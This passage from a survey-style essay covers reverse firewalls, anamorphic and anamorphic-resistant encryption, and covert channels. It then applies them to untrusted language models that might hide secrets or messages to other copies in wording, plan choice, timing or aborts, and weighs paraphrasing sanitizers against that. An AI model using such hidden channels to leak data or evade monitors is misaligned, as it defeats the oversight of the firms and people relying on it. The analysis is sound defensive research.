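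and the firewall can compute g to this power as k · cʸ′ · dˣ′ · gˣ′ʸ′. It replaces g with a random power of itself as well. When Alice replies, it divides each vᵢ by uᵢʸ′, so that Bob can decrypt with his original y.

Bob's firewall is robust. Alice's firewall protects her against eavesdroppers by itself, but she also needs a copy of Bob's to block secret triggers from him.

They then extended the method to *private function evaluation*, where Alice has a secret function, Bob has a secret input, and Bob learns only the result. Alice sends her function as a *garbled circuit*, an encrypted circuit in which two random tags, T₀ and T₁, stand for the values 0 and 1 at each gate. The firewall can't tell which tag is which, so the obvious way to randomize them is to multiply both by the same random number. This leaves the ratio T₀/T₁ unchanged, so a tampered program could hide a payload in it.

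The solution pairs each tag with a second, encrypted bit, which Bob uses to choose the next ciphertext to open. The firewall multiplies only the tag whose bit is 1 by a second random number, without decrypting anything, and this changes the ratio. It can also flip these bits at random. Each gate takes a fixed number of group elements, whereas in an earlier re-randomizable design the number grew with the square of the security parameter.

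### Converting any protocol

Designing a firewall for each protocol separately takes a lot of work. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also give a conversion that works for every protocol, provided Alice only needs to stop leaks to eavesdroppers. Each party first sends the others an ElGamal public key. The parties then encrypt every message under the recipient's key, and the firewalls re-randomize both the keys and the ciphertexts.

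A tampered program could still leak information by ending the protocol early, so in the converted protocol, a party that wants to stop sends an encrypted stop message and keeps going until the scheduled end. The conversion adds at most one broadcast message per party, plus the overhead of encrypting everything with ElGamal.

The conversion does not prevent leaks to the recipient. If Alice's program sends Bob her PIN, the firewall will re-randomize the encrypted PIN and Bob will decrypt it. The conversion can also interfere with a better firewall. A firewall that needs to examine or change Alice's messages can't do so once they are encrypted, and can't even test whether two of them are equal. Designers may therefore have to choose between a firewall that stops all leaks to eavesdroppers and one that preserves the security of the original protocol.

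### Combining protocols

Real software runs many protocols at once, and a proof about one of them in isolation may not hold when the others are running too. In 2022, Chakraborty and colleagues brought reverse firewalls into the *universal composability* framework, where a proof remains valid whatever else is running, so designers can build a large protocol from parts already proved secure. Before that, the team points out, each paper that reused the same firewalled signatures had to include a new proof of their security.

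One of their parts is a commitment to a single bit, which the firewall can either refresh or flip. The public parameters contain group elements g, h, T₁ and T₂. Alice's program encodes the bit as w = 1 or w = −1, picks a random exponent t, and sends

(gᵗ · T₁ʷ, hᵗ · T₂ʷ).

The firewall refreshes the commitment by multiplying the two numbers by gᵗ′ and hᵗ′. If it first replaces both numbers with their inverses, w changes sign and the bit flips, but the firewall never learns the bit's value.

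This is enough for a fair coin toss. Each program commits to a string of bits, its firewall flips a random selection of them, and everyone then opens their commitments and combines the strings with XOR. Even if a tampered program chooses its string badly, the others see a uniformly random string. The firewall tells its own program which bits it flipped, so that the program can compute the same result as everyone else.

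Chakraborty and colleagues use coin tossing, commitments and re-randomizable proofs to adapt a classical method for making protocols secure against cheating participants. The result covers essentially any joint computation, as long as the tampering is specious, meaning that testing wouldn't reveal it. However, the commitments are large. Committing to a string of λ bits takes 2λ group elements, so a 16-byte key takes 8,192 bytes at 32 bytes per element.

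*Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Authenticated Key Exchange* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brings key agreement into the same framework. Its definition explicitly requires that neither side can steer the key, and it covers programs that misbehave only when they receive a secret trigger. The firewalls are also transparent, so Alice and Bob don't have to know they exist.

### Internet connections and messaging apps

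A secure internet connection begins with a *handshake*, in which the two computers agree on keys, and continues with the *record layer*, which carries the actual data. *Designing Reverse Firewalls for the Real World* (Bossuat, Bultel and colleagues, 2020) argues that a firewall for the handshake isn't enough. The tampered program knows the session key, so it can choose messages whose ciphertexts form a pattern that the attacker recognizes. Fast encryption doesn't let the firewall re-randomize those ciphertexts. Dodis and colleagues had left this weakness open.

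Bossuat and colleagues therefore give the firewall a key. Their handshake produces two keys, one that only Alice's computer and the server share and another that the firewall also has. The first protects the data from the firewall. The firewall uses the second to add another layer of encryption, which hides any pattern in the ciphertexts from an attacker on the network. The messages keep their usual format, so a tampered program can't detect whether the firewall is on and wait until it's off.

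This departs from the original idea that a firewall shares no secrets with anyone, though a corrupt firewall still can't read the data. The design also requires the server to follow the protocol. Bossuat and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a dishonest server could forward everything it receives to the attacker. They do, however, allow Alice's program to misbehave in any way that the server accepts.

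Messaging apps are harder to protect because people send messages while the other person is offline, and a conversation can last for years. The Signal protocol deals with this by agreeing on new keys as the conversation goes on, so that someone who steals one key can't read all the earlier and later messages. A firewall would have to handle each of these key agreements, and the two phones would have to accept the firewall's changes while still detecting changes made by an attacker.

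Dodis, Magri and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Guarding the Signal* with the first secure messaging protocol with reverse firewalls. They adapt X3DH, the step that sets up the first key between two people, and define a new building block, *continuous key agreement with tamper detection*, for the keys that follow. This building block keeps working when an active attacker can tamper with part of the key exchange. The protection applies to tampered programs that maintain functionality.

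The overhead compared with ordinary Signal is constant. This describes how the overhead grows, not a measured running time, so we can't tell from it how much slower a phone would be.

All the Diffie-Hellman constructions would fail against a large quantum computer, which could compute the secret exponents. Duverger and colleagues have used Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist such computers, to build a re-randomizable way to send a session key. They also checked the security of their key exchange with CryptoVerif, a program for verifying cryptographic proofs.

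### Moving among equivalent messages

These constructions rely on the same algebraic property. Many different messages work equally well for the recipient, and the firewall can replace any one of them with a random other one without knowing the secret. In the ElGamal example, 11 ciphertexts decrypt to 9, and multiplying by (gʳ′, hʳ′) can turn any of them into any other. In key agreement, the firewall also changes the key, but it changes it for both sides at once, so the new run of the protocol is as good as the old one. Unique ciphertexts and unique signatures are the extreme case, where only one message works and the firewall can leave it unchanged. The extra layer of encryption in Bossuat and colleagues' record layer is an exception, because the firewall holds a key for it.

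An attacker on the network can re-randomize ciphertexts just as the firewall can. Under the usual standard for encryption against active attackers, the attacker can request the decryption of any ciphertext except the target. No re-randomizable scheme can meet this standard, because the attacker could re-randomize the target and request the decryption of the result. Dodis and colleagues use a slightly weaker standard, under which requests to decrypt other encryptions of the target message are also refused. Re-randomizable schemes that meet this standard exist, but they are relatively slow.

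Dodis and colleagues prove that the simplest protocols require this property. Suppose Alice sends Bob a single message encrypted under his public key, and a firewall keeps it secure against eavesdroppers even when her program has been tampered with. Then her honest program and the firewall can be combined into a re-randomizable encryption scheme. Running the program and passing its output through the firewall encrypts a message, and passing the result through the firewall again re-randomizes it.

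## What cryptography proves cannot be removed

A firewall can re-randomize the part of a message that makes no difference to its recipient. The rest must arrive as the sender intended, and a tampered program can hide a payload there too. Cryptographers have proved that no firewall can remove some of these payloads. For encryption, they have also worked out the least space a design can leave for the other payloads.

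### A value the recipient has to learn

Commitments give the simplest proof. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz observe that no firewall can strongly prevent leaks to Bob through an opening. The argument for this has three premises. Suppose Alice enters a bid of 5,000 in a sealed auction.

1. The protocol exists to tell Bob the bid. Whatever value Alice enters, Bob must end up with that value.
2. The firewall must preserve this. It doesn't know what Alice entered, so it has to deliver any value that an honest program might have committed to.
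3. The tampered program can choose the value. It can look up Alice's PIN, 4821, and then follow the protocol exactly as if she had entered a bid of 4,821.

The firewall now receives the same messages that an honest program would send for a bid of 4,821. It has to deliver 4,821 when the program is honest, so it delivers 4,821 here too. In the LEAK game, the adversary picked 5,000 as Alice's input, so when Bob receives 4,821, the adversary knows that her program has been tampered with.

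This argument doesn't depend on the mathematics of the commitment or on anyone's computing power, so a better firewall wouldn't help. If the auction allows 10,000 different bids, the residual capacity is 13.3 bits.

The only way to avoid this is to give up a premise. A firewall that rounds every bid down to a multiple of 1,000 leaves ten possible values, or 3.3 bits, but then Alice can't bid 5,200. Alice could tell the firewall her bid, but then the firewall would hold one of her secrets. Or she could accept the weak guarantee, which assumes that the program maintains functionality and therefore commits to the bid she entered.

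The weak guarantee helps because Alice entered a specific number. If she had asked the program to pick a reasonable bid, every reasonable bid would maintain functionality, and the program could choose among them according to her PIN. The email model could likewise leak a secret through its choice to offer a customer nine or ten o'clock.

### Why a shared key isn't enough

If Alice and Bob already share a secret key, fast encryption with unique ciphertexts protects them against any tampered program that still works correctly. But Dodis and colleagues prove that protecting them against every tampered program requires slower public-key techniques, even with a firewall.

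A protocol with a single message shows why. The tampered program ignores the shared key and encrypts Alice's message with a key that the attacker knows. The firewall knows neither key, so it can't tell this ciphertext from an honest one. Any change it makes to a ciphertext must still let the right key decrypt it, for every key that Alice and Bob might have shared. The attacker's key is one of those, so the attacker can still decrypt the message.

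Public-key encryption solves this because the firewall can use Bob's public key. In the toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23, Bob's secret key was 3 and his public key 8. Suppose the attacker's secret key is 2 and public key is 4. The tampered program encrypts the message 9 under the attacker's key with the random exponent 4, which gives (16, 4). Without a firewall, the attacker would compute 16² = 3, divide 4 by 3 and get 9.

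The firewall picks the exponent 5 and multiplies the two numbers by 2⁵ = 9 and 8⁵ = 16, which gives (6, 18). The attacker now computes 6² = 13, divides 18 by 13 and gets 12 instead of the message. The firewall has mixed in a random power of Bob's public key, which the attacker can't remove in a large group. The message hasn't leaked, although Bob can't recover it either.

### Hiding messages from someone who can decrypt

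Many widely used encryption schemes don't allow re-randomization. A warden who can't alter the ciphertexts might instead check every message, using all the decryption keys. *Anamorphic-Resistant Encryption; Or Why the Encryption Debate is Still Alive* (Dodis and Goldin, 2025) describes a folklore belief that this wouldn't help, because secure encryption always leaves room for hidden messages.

The belief starts from *semantic security*, the standard requirement that a ciphertext reveal nothing about its message to anyone without the key. Public-key encryption needs random numbers to meet this requirement, and a program can hide a payload in them, as the biased-ciphertext attack shows.

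*Anamorphic Encryption* (Persiano, Phan and Yung, 2022) made the idea precise. Its warden is a dictator who can force citizens to hand over their secret keys. Bob prepares by creating an extra key, the *double key*, which he shares only with Alice. When the dictator demands his secret key, Bob hands over the ordinary one, which decrypts Alice's ciphertext to an innocent message. The double key reveals a second message in the same ciphertext.

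In the formal test, the dictator receives Bob's public key and ordinary secret key and submits pairs of messages, one innocent and one hidden. He gets back either normal encryptions of the innocent messages or ciphertexts that also contain the hidden ones. The scheme is *anamorphic* if he can't tell which he received. A new scheme with this property would be little use, because the dictator could ban it, so Persiano and colleagues set out to show that well-established schemes already have it.

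In another scenario, a dictator tells the sender what to write. For example, a dissident might have to send a newspaper a false statement encrypted under the newspaper's public key. By choosing the encryption's random numbers carefully, the dissident can make the same ciphertext decrypt to a different message under a human rights organization's key. This fails if the dictator also chooses the random numbers, because the sender then has nothing left to choose.

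Some real systems leave plenty of room for hidden information. In *Crypto Wars in Secure Messaging*, Giustolisi, Lenzini and colleagues (2025) built two hidden channels into the Signal protocol that work even if the authorities can decrypt everything. They implemented both in Signal's official library and Android app with little overhead, and proved that the traffic is indistinguishable from ordinary Signal traffic.

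### Starting without a shared secret

*How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* (Horel, Park and colleagues, 2018) shows that Alice and Bob can communicate secretly without first sharing a key in private, as they had to with the double key. In the paper's setting, the government chooses the encryption scheme, holds all the keys and arrests anyone whose decrypted messages look suspicious. The scheme only has to be semantically secure against outsiders, which a government might want so that foreign powers can't read its citizens' messages.

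Horel and colleagues show that a government can defeat any hiding method if it can choose the form of innocent messages after seeing the method and nothing limits its choice. For example, the obvious method is for everyone to use a published function that labels each ciphertext 0 or 1, but a government that knows the function can choose a secure encryption scheme whose ciphertexts all have the label 0.

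Semantic security provides that limit. Alice and Bob first send ordinary, honest ciphertexts and compare them in pairs as numbers. They write down 1 if the first of a pair is larger and 0 otherwise. For example, 7718 and 2207 give 1, then 1184 and 9045 give 0.

For two independent encryptions of the same message, both orders are equally likely, so the bit is fair. Alice's messages differ, but comparing two numbers is an efficient test that doesn't use the secret key, and semantic security means no such test can distinguish her ciphertexts from encryptions of zero. So the bits are almost perfectly fair whichever secure scheme the government chose.

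The government can compute these bits too, but it had to choose its scheme before they existed. Alice and Bob use the bits to select a labelling function, then pick ciphertexts whose labels encode the messages of a Diffie-Hellman key agreement. The labels look random because Diffie-Hellman messages do. Once Alice and Bob share a key, they encrypt the real payload with it and send the result the same way. At seven bits per ciphertext, each 256-bit message in the key agreement would take 37 ciphertexts.

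The proof needs the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption or a similar one. It also assumes that citizens can run their own software and choose their own random numbers. Horel and colleagues also warn that a government with more computing power than its rivals could require encryption just weak enough for it to break. That government might then be able to detect the hidden messages while foreign powers could not.

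This government only reads messages. A firewall that re-randomized every ciphertext would also randomize the labels and destroy the payload. These results therefore show that a hidden payload can get past a passive warden who holds every key, but they don't contradict the guarantees for firewalls.

### Where the folklore fails

A sender who hides k bits by searching for a suitable ciphertext needs about 2ᵏ attempts. In *Limits of Black-Box Anamorphic Encryption*, Catalano, Giunta and Migliaro prove that no method can do much better if it works for every encryption scheme and uses the scheme only by running it. Such a method can't usefully modify a ciphertext, so it can only choose among those it has computed. Choosing one of q ciphertexts conveys at most log₂ q bits. An efficient sender can compute only polynomially many ciphertexts in the security parameter λ, so the limit is a constant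 times log λ bits. The Signal channels aren't subject to this limit because they exploit features of one protocol.

In *Generic Anamorphic Encryption, Revisited*, the same three researchers present a secure scheme for which the search method fails altogether. They modify an ordinary scheme so that one secret message, m\*, has only a few possible ciphertexts. The public key contains a scrambled form of m\* that outsiders can't reverse, so the scheme stays secure. But the secret key contains m\* itself, so a dictator who has that key can use m\* to test for hidden messages.

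Suppose m\* has 16 ciphertexts. The dictator has Alice's program encrypt m\* twice, first with 0 as the hidden message and then with 1. An honest program ignores the hidden messages and produces the same ciphertext twice with probability 1/16. A program that hides them can never produce the same ciphertext both times, because Bob couldn't tell whether it meant 0 or 1. In 100 such tests, an honest program would produce about six matches, and the chance of no matches is about 0.2%.

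Catalano and colleagues extend this to every method that works for all schemes and keeps no record between messages. If Alice and Bob keep count of their messages, the same ciphertext can mean 0 one time and 1 the next, so this test no longer detects them. The search method also remains secure for schemes in which every message has very many ciphertexts. Catalano and colleagues admit that their example is artificial, but it shows that the folklore isn't true of every secure scheme.

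### Encryption that leaves little room

Dodis and Goldin turned this weakness into a design goal, *anamorphic-resistant* encryption, which makes hidden communication either impossible or extremely slow. They describe three worlds and give strong evidence that all three are possible. In Privatopia, encryption allows fast hidden communication even after users give up their keys. Dictatoria and Warrantland have no convenient way to hide messages, but the authorities need the users' cooperation only in Warrantland.

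Migliaro's doctoral thesis, *Anamorphic Encryption*, describes a scheme in which Alice's program picks a starting value and must pass it through a hash function, whose output supplies the random numbers for the encryption. The program also encrypts the starting value under a second public key that belongs to the authority, so the authority can check that the program followed the rules. Alice can still try different starting values until she likes the resulting ciphertext, but she can't choose the ciphertext directly.

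The proof treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, an idealized function that returns an independent random value for every new input. Avitabile, Botta and colleagues object in *The Malice of ELFs* (2026) that such proofs don't cover hiding methods that exploit the internal workings of a real hash function.

They replace the hash function with an *extremely lossy function*, which comes in two versions. One never gives the same output for two different inputs, and the other has only a small number of possible outputs. Anyone with limited computing time has trouble telling which version they have.

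Suppose the lossy version has 1,000 outputs. If Alice's random numbers have to come from those outputs, she has only 1,000 choices for a given message and can hide at most about 10 bits. If she could reliably send 40 bits with the other version, anyone could find out which version they had by trying to send a 40-bit message and seeing whether it arrived. Since the two versions are hard to tell apart, she can't reliably send 40 bits with either. The limit rises with the computing time available to Alice and Bob, because a more powerful user could tell the versions apart unless the lossy one had more outputs.

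*Anamorphic Resistant Encryption* (Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues, 2025) reduces the hidden message further, to zero bits. In its first scheme, a few secret messages use the lossy version and so, like m\*, have few ciphertexts. The authority knows these messages and can test for repeated ciphertexts. The second scheme lets the authority construct such messages with a trapdoor in a hash function.

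The table follows Migliaro's comparison of the schemes. "Early" means the dictator has the secret key while choosing test messages, and "late" means he receives it only afterwards. *Public parameters* are values that an authority publishes for everyone to use while keeping a secret trapdoor for them.

| Scheme | Dictator gets the key | Hidden bits per ciphertext | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
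| Dodis and Goldin | Late | O(log λ) | Public parameters, random oracle |
| Carnemolla and colleagues, first scheme | Early | 0 | Public parameters, obfuscation, lossy and one-way functions |
| Carnemolla and colleagues, second scheme | Early | 0 | Random oracle, lossy functions with extra structure |
| Avitabile and colleagues, most practical scheme | Late | O(log λ) | Public parameters, a strong form of the Diffie-Hellman assumption |
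| Avitabile and colleagues, combined scheme | Early or late | 0 if early, O(log λ) if late | Public parameters, obfuscation |

*Obfuscation* here means indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. It is powerful but far too slow for everyday use. Avitabile and colleagues say their most practical scheme is "approaching practicality".

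### What log λ means at 128 bits

For λ = 128, log₂ λ is 7. Seven hidden bits per ciphertext would be enough to send a four-digit PIN in two ciphertexts and a 128-bit key in 19.

But O(log λ) allows any constant multiple of 7. If the multiple is two, one ciphertext can carry 14 bits, enough for a whole PIN, and finding such a ciphertext takes a fraction of a second. These schemes could therefore let a PIN through, although they would make it very slow to send a large file, such as a model's weights.

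The zero in the table means that if a method hides even one bit, a dictator who knows the special messages and makes Alice encrypt them can detect it. If nobody runs this test, the scheme may still carry hidden messages.

Carnemolla and colleagues also prove that algorithm-substitution attacks on public-key encryption are essentially equivalent to anamorphic encryption. The same technique that gives Alice a secret channel can let a tampered program leak her data. A firm could therefore use a resistant scheme to limit what tampered encryption software leaks, even without a firewall. None of these schemes limits what the software can put in the message itself.

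### Channels outside the model

The definitions also leave out several things that an observer can see.

*Timing* is the most obvious channel. If a program can choose among eight recognizable delays, each reply carries three bits, and five replies are enough to leak a four-digit PIN. The fixed delay that Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz suggest has to be longer than an honest program ever needs. With more than two parties, the designer also has to consider the timing each party sees and the order in which Alice receives their messages, so the firewall may have to delay incoming messages too.

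Message length can't carry hidden information in most of the protocols discussed so far, because they exchange a fixed number of group elements. But real emails and files vary in size, and encryption usually reveals roughly how long a message is. A sender who can choose among 256 lengths can therefore use that choice to convey eight bits.

The usual remedy is to pad every message to the same size. With ElGamal, the firewall can do this itself by adding encrypted blank blocks, since anyone can encrypt with Bob's public key. This hides the length from an eavesdropper, though Bob can still count the real blocks. If a single size would waste too much space, messages can be padded to one of four standard sizes, but the choice of size can then reveal up to two bits per message.

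Even *session numbers*, which tell simultaneous conversations apart, can carry a payload if the program picks them at random. Dodis and colleagues recommend using a counter, which leaves the program no choice of number.

*Refusals and aborts* are harder to handle. Under Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's definition, a program that stops early breaks the protocol's functionality, so weak guarantees don't cover it. Their general conversion hides an early stop from eavesdroppers but not from Bob, because he doesn't receive what he was waiting for.

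A firewall can at least make all failures look alike. Dodis and colleagues define firewalls that *detect failure* as those that can check from the messages alone whether a run is valid and replace an invalid one with a standard stop signal. If the firewall also sends that signal at a fixed time, the program can convey only whether the run failed, which is one bit.

An operator can reduce this leakage further by taking the program out of service after its first failure. Over 1,000 planned runs, the program can then fail on any one run or on none, which gives 1,001 possibilities, or about 10 bits in total instead of 1,000. Programs that nobody has tampered with sometimes fail too, so this strict rule will also remove some of them.

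### If the hard problems turn out to be easy

Most firewall guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the adversary to solve. The theorem about unique ciphertexts and the impossibility proof for commitments don't rely on this assumption.

Re-randomized ElGamal encryption falls in between. If a mathematical breakthrough let an observer compute the secret exponents, the observer could decrypt every message on the network, including a PIN that a tampered program encrypted in place of Alice's message. But the observer still couldn't recover a payload hidden in the program's choice of random number, because the firewall's own random exponent made every valid ciphertext for that message equally likely.

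AI models have recently become good at this kind of mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of AES, the most widely used fast cipher, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affects systems in current use.

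In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that results like the one on HAWK are easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. An attack that only makes a long computation somewhat faster is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum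 cryptography by the first half of 2027.

*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that the statement doesn't identify any affected algorithm or specify whether elliptic-curve cryptography is affected. Diffie-Hellman and ElGamal usually use elliptic curves today, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries matter for reverse firewalls. The published literature contains no break of the assumptions behind the firewalls.

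Someone who installs a firewall against a model skilled at cryptanalysis should still plan for the firewall's cryptography to be broken. The recipient of the hidden message may be another copy of the model with the same skill, and it can store today's traffic and decrypt it later. Firewalls based on Kyber, such as the one by Duverger and colleagues, are a more cautious choice than those based on Diffie-Hellman, since one of NIST's post-quantum standards derives from Kyber. But the attack on HAWK shows that a design meant to resist quantum computers isn't necessarily safe.

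A skilled model could also help the warden. Many hiding methods depend on keyed functions that look random, and anyone who can break such a function can find the payload. How much each side gains depends on which problems models can solve. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), calls this an ideal time for AI to improve at cryptanalysis because the world is just now choosing new algorithms, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in "Minicrypt".

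Minicrypt is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world that has one-way functions but no public-key encryption. Dodis and colleagues' theorem implies that no reverse firewall in this world could protect Alice's messages against every tampered program, even if she and Bob already shared a key. Hiding messages would still be possible, because Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's method needs only one-way functions and a shared key. Alice and Bob could still use encryption with unique ciphertexts, which also needs only one-way functions, but it would protect them only against programs that maintain functionality.

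## What carries over from ciphertexts to natural language

The guarantees of reverse firewalls depend on hard mathematical problems and on four other assumptions: it is exactly clear which messages are equivalent, one of the equivalents can be picked at random quickly, the protocol has a fixed purpose, and an honest program exists for comparison. ElGamal encryption meets all four, but a language model's email meets the first three only in part and the last not at all.

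### When two texts are equivalent

In the toy group, each message has 11 ciphertexts, and no ciphertext belongs to two messages. A firewall that swaps a ciphertext for another of the same 11 therefore can't change the message.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) makes the same assumption that every symbol belongs to exactly one class of synonyms, and each class has one meaning. The hider chooses only the meaning, and a random rule that the sender and receiver fixed in advance determines the symbol. Huo and Xiang calculate how much hidden information survives an attack and conclude that hiding it in meanings isn't always better than hiding it in symbols, partly because there are usually fewer meanings than symbols to choose from.

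Real text doesn't divide neatly into equivalence classes. If A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A has to be equivalent to C, or the classes overlap. Most readers would accept "about $11,500" in place of "$11,457", then "more than $11,000" in place of "about $11,500", and then "more than $10,000" in place of "more than $11,000". But a bank that needs the original figure can't use "more than $10,000".

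Whether two wordings are equivalent also depends on the reader. A customer doesn't care whether the call "starts" or "begins" at nine, but the difference matters to a student who asked for a sentence with the verb "begin".

A firm can define exact classes of equivalent replies by narrowing the task. If a reply may only confirm one of 16 appointment slots, two replies are equivalent when they confirm the same slot. Nobody has defined such classes for open-ended emails.

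### Choosing among equivalents

An ElGamal firewall makes all 11 ciphertexts equally likely without learning the message. No known operation does this for English, so a rewriter has to read the text and decide what it means.

The rewriter is usually another language model with written instructions. Dimgba and Williams, for example, told a small model to change the wording and syntax but keep the meaning, facts, constraints and useful detail. These instructions replace the mathematical definition of equivalence, and the model may apply them differently from one email to the next.

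Each possible rewrite must have the same probability for every original wording with the same meaning, but the rewrites don't have to be equally likely. Suppose a rewriter can announce a call with either "Your call is at nine" or "We'll call you at nine". It picks the first 80% of the time if the original contained "starts", and 60% of the time if it contained "begins". Either sentence is fine for the customer, but the choice still reveals about 0.035 bits about the original word.

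A deterministic rewriter doesn't solve this, because it can still turn two wordings of the same meaning into different outputs. A randomized rewriter doesn't solve it either if the original wording influences its random choices.

### What the text is supposed to do

A protocol's functionality requirements can settle the result exactly, as when Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz require Bob to end up with the message he chose.

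Requests to a language model rarely determine the result so precisely. "Plan our office move", for example, may allow thousands of plans. A tampered model that picks any of them still maintains functionality, so the weak guarantees protect less as the task becomes more open-ended.

A firewall must also have only a negligible probability of breaking the protocol, even when several firewalls are stacked. Language models make mistakes far more often than that. If a rewriter preserves the meaning 97% of the time and its errors are independent, ten rewriters in a row preserve it only about 74% of the time.

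### No honest model to compare with

The LEAK game compares a tampered program with an honest one that follows the published protocol, both behind the same firewall. This gives "hidden information" a precise meaning, because anything the honest program would have sent is part of the protocol.

An untrusted language model has no specification of the right reply to each email. Its developers chose the training data and method, but they didn't write down the replies, and a firm that could do so wouldn't need the model.

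This is the hardest condition to meet. A firm can make equivalence more exact by restricting the format, improve its rewriter, and describe the task in more detail. But even if it restricts the model to eight acceptable plans, it doesn't know which one an honest model would have recommended, so it can't tell whether the model's choice is its best judgment or a three-bit message.

If the firm compares the model with another one that it trusts, any difference it finds may have nothing to do with a payload. Anwar and colleagues note that normal reasoning varies substantially between models and training methods. Comparing the model with a second copy of itself would not reveal a payload that comes from the weights, because the payload would appear in both.

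A better comparison uses the same model with a different secret. The firm replaces the PIN 4821 with 7306, generates many replies to the same email with each PIN, and checks whether the distribution of replies changes. A reply about an appointment shouldn't depend on the PIN, so the firm doesn't need an honest model to compare against. But the firm must know which secret to vary, and the secret must have no legitimate effect on the answer, as an account balance would on a reply about an overdraft. The test also can't cover information that the model generated itself, such as a plan intended for another copy.

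### A sanitizer that keeps only the meaning

Even without an honest model, it is possible to limit how much a reply can leak. Consider an idealized sanitizer with two trusted parts:

1. An extractor reads the model's output X and reduces it to its meaning M, for example "confirm the call for nine o'clock".
2. A writer receives M and writes a new text Y. It sees neither X nor the secret, and it makes its own random choices.

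Let S be the secret. Since the writer works from M alone, Y reveals nothing about S to someone who already knows M. In symbols, I(S; Y | M) = 0. The information that M and Y together give about S can be split up in two ways:

I(S; M, Y) = I(S; M) + I(S; Y | M) = I(S; Y) + I(S; M | Y).

The term I(S; Y | M) is zero and I(S; M | Y) can't be negative, so I(S; Y) is at most I(S; M). This is the *data-processing inequality*, which says that processing a message can't add information about where it came from. Also, I(S; M) equals H(M) − H(M | S), and H(M | S) can't be negative. Therefore

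I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; M) ≤ H(M).

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives the same bound for an ideal paraphraser, but measures the entropy given the context. For example, someone who knows that the customer asked for a time learns nothing from seeing one in the reply, so only the choice of time can carry a payload.

The bound holds for any code and any amount of computing power. It also holds if the model and the recipient share a key, as long as the writer's random choices don't depend on that key. In this respect it is stronger than most reverse firewalls' guarantees. But the bound only limits the leak, and H(M) may be large.

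H(M) also depends on how often the model expresses each meaning, which a tampered model controls. An honest model might recommend one of eight plans 90% of the time, while a tampered one recommends all eight equally often. Counting the meanings that the sanitizer would accept is therefore safer. If there are N, a reply can leak at most log₂ N bits.

### Forty word choices and eight plans

Suppose a reply has 40 places where either of two words would do, and recommends one of eight equally good plans. There are 2⁴⁰ · 8 = 2⁴³ possible replies, so it can carry 43 bits. A perfect sanitizer that preserves only meaning removes the 40 bits in the wording, but it has to preserve the plan, which carries the other 3 bits.

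| | Before sanitizing | After sanitizing |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in the wording | 40 | 0 |
| Bits in the choice of plan | 3 | 3 |
| Total bits per reply | 43 | 3 |
| Replies needed for a four-digit PIN | 1 | 5 |
| Replies needed for a 256-bit key | 6 | 86 |

The sanitizer removes 93% of the capacity, but a firm that sends 1,000 such replies a day would still leak the whole key in about two hours. It protects large secrets much better, since leaking a one-terabyte set of weights would take about 2.7 trillion replies.

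The trusted layer could remove the last three bits by choosing one of the eight plans at random, but it would first have to find all eight and judge for itself that they are equally good.

Forty bits is a modest estimate of how much information the wording of an email can hide. Norelli and Bronstein (2026) show in *LLMs Can Hide Text in Other Text of the Same Length* that a coherent text can hide a completely different meaningful text with the same number of tokens. An open model with 8 billion parameters can do this in seconds on an ordinary laptop. The model that generated the texts gave them probability scores within the range of its scores for 1,000 real Reddit posts.

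The method works well when the hidden text is predictable, as ordinary prose is, so a visible text can't hide every payload of its own length. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random-looking string, the visible text became gibberish. An encrypted key also looks random, so it would be much harder to hide with this method than a paragraph of the same length. A sanitizer that preserves only the visible text's meaning would destroy either payload, because recovering it requires the exact wording.

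### When the extraction is imperfect

A real sanitizer may let some of the original wording influence the new text. Then I(S; Y | M) is no longer zero, and the bound becomes

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; M) + I(S; Y | M).

The extra term is the part of the payload that survives in the wording. Suppose the rewriter leaves each of the 40 words alone with probability one half and otherwise chooses the word by coin flip. Each word then matches the original 75% of the time, which gives the recipient 0.19 bits. Together the words carry about 7.5 bits, more than twice as much as the choice of plan. The whole reply can leak about 10.5 bits, so leaking the 256-bit key takes only 25 replies.

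The amount of detail in M affects both how much can leak and how useful the output is. If the extractor copies whole sentences into M, the writer may follow the formula perfectly and still pass on the payload. If M is the original text, the bound is back at 43 bits. If M contains too little detail, less hidden information leaks, but the customer may not find out when the call is.

The writer can also leak information itself. If the firm gives it the customer's full record and tells it to keep the PIN secret, the writer's wording may depend on the PIN, as happened with the models that Fairoze and colleagues tested. The bound then fails even if the extractor is perfect. The writer should therefore receive only the information required for the new text.

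### When form is content

The sanitizer must also be told which features of the text matter to the user, because in some kinds of writing the form is part of what the user asked for.

A rewriter that kept only a sonnet's literal meaning would turn it into prose. It could instead record the subject, rhyme scheme and number of lines in M, and have the writer compose a new sonnet. This would remove most payloads, but the user would get a different poem. If the user wants the original for its exact words, those words belong to M, which leaves almost nothing to randomize. Georges Perec wrote a novel, *La Disparition*, without the letter "e", and a paraphrase that kept the plot but used the letter would lose the point of the book. Norelli and Bronstein mention readers who found it hard to believe that Perec meant what he wrote, since he may have chosen each phrase just to avoid the letter. The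 same doubt applies to a model that may have chosen its words to carry a payload.

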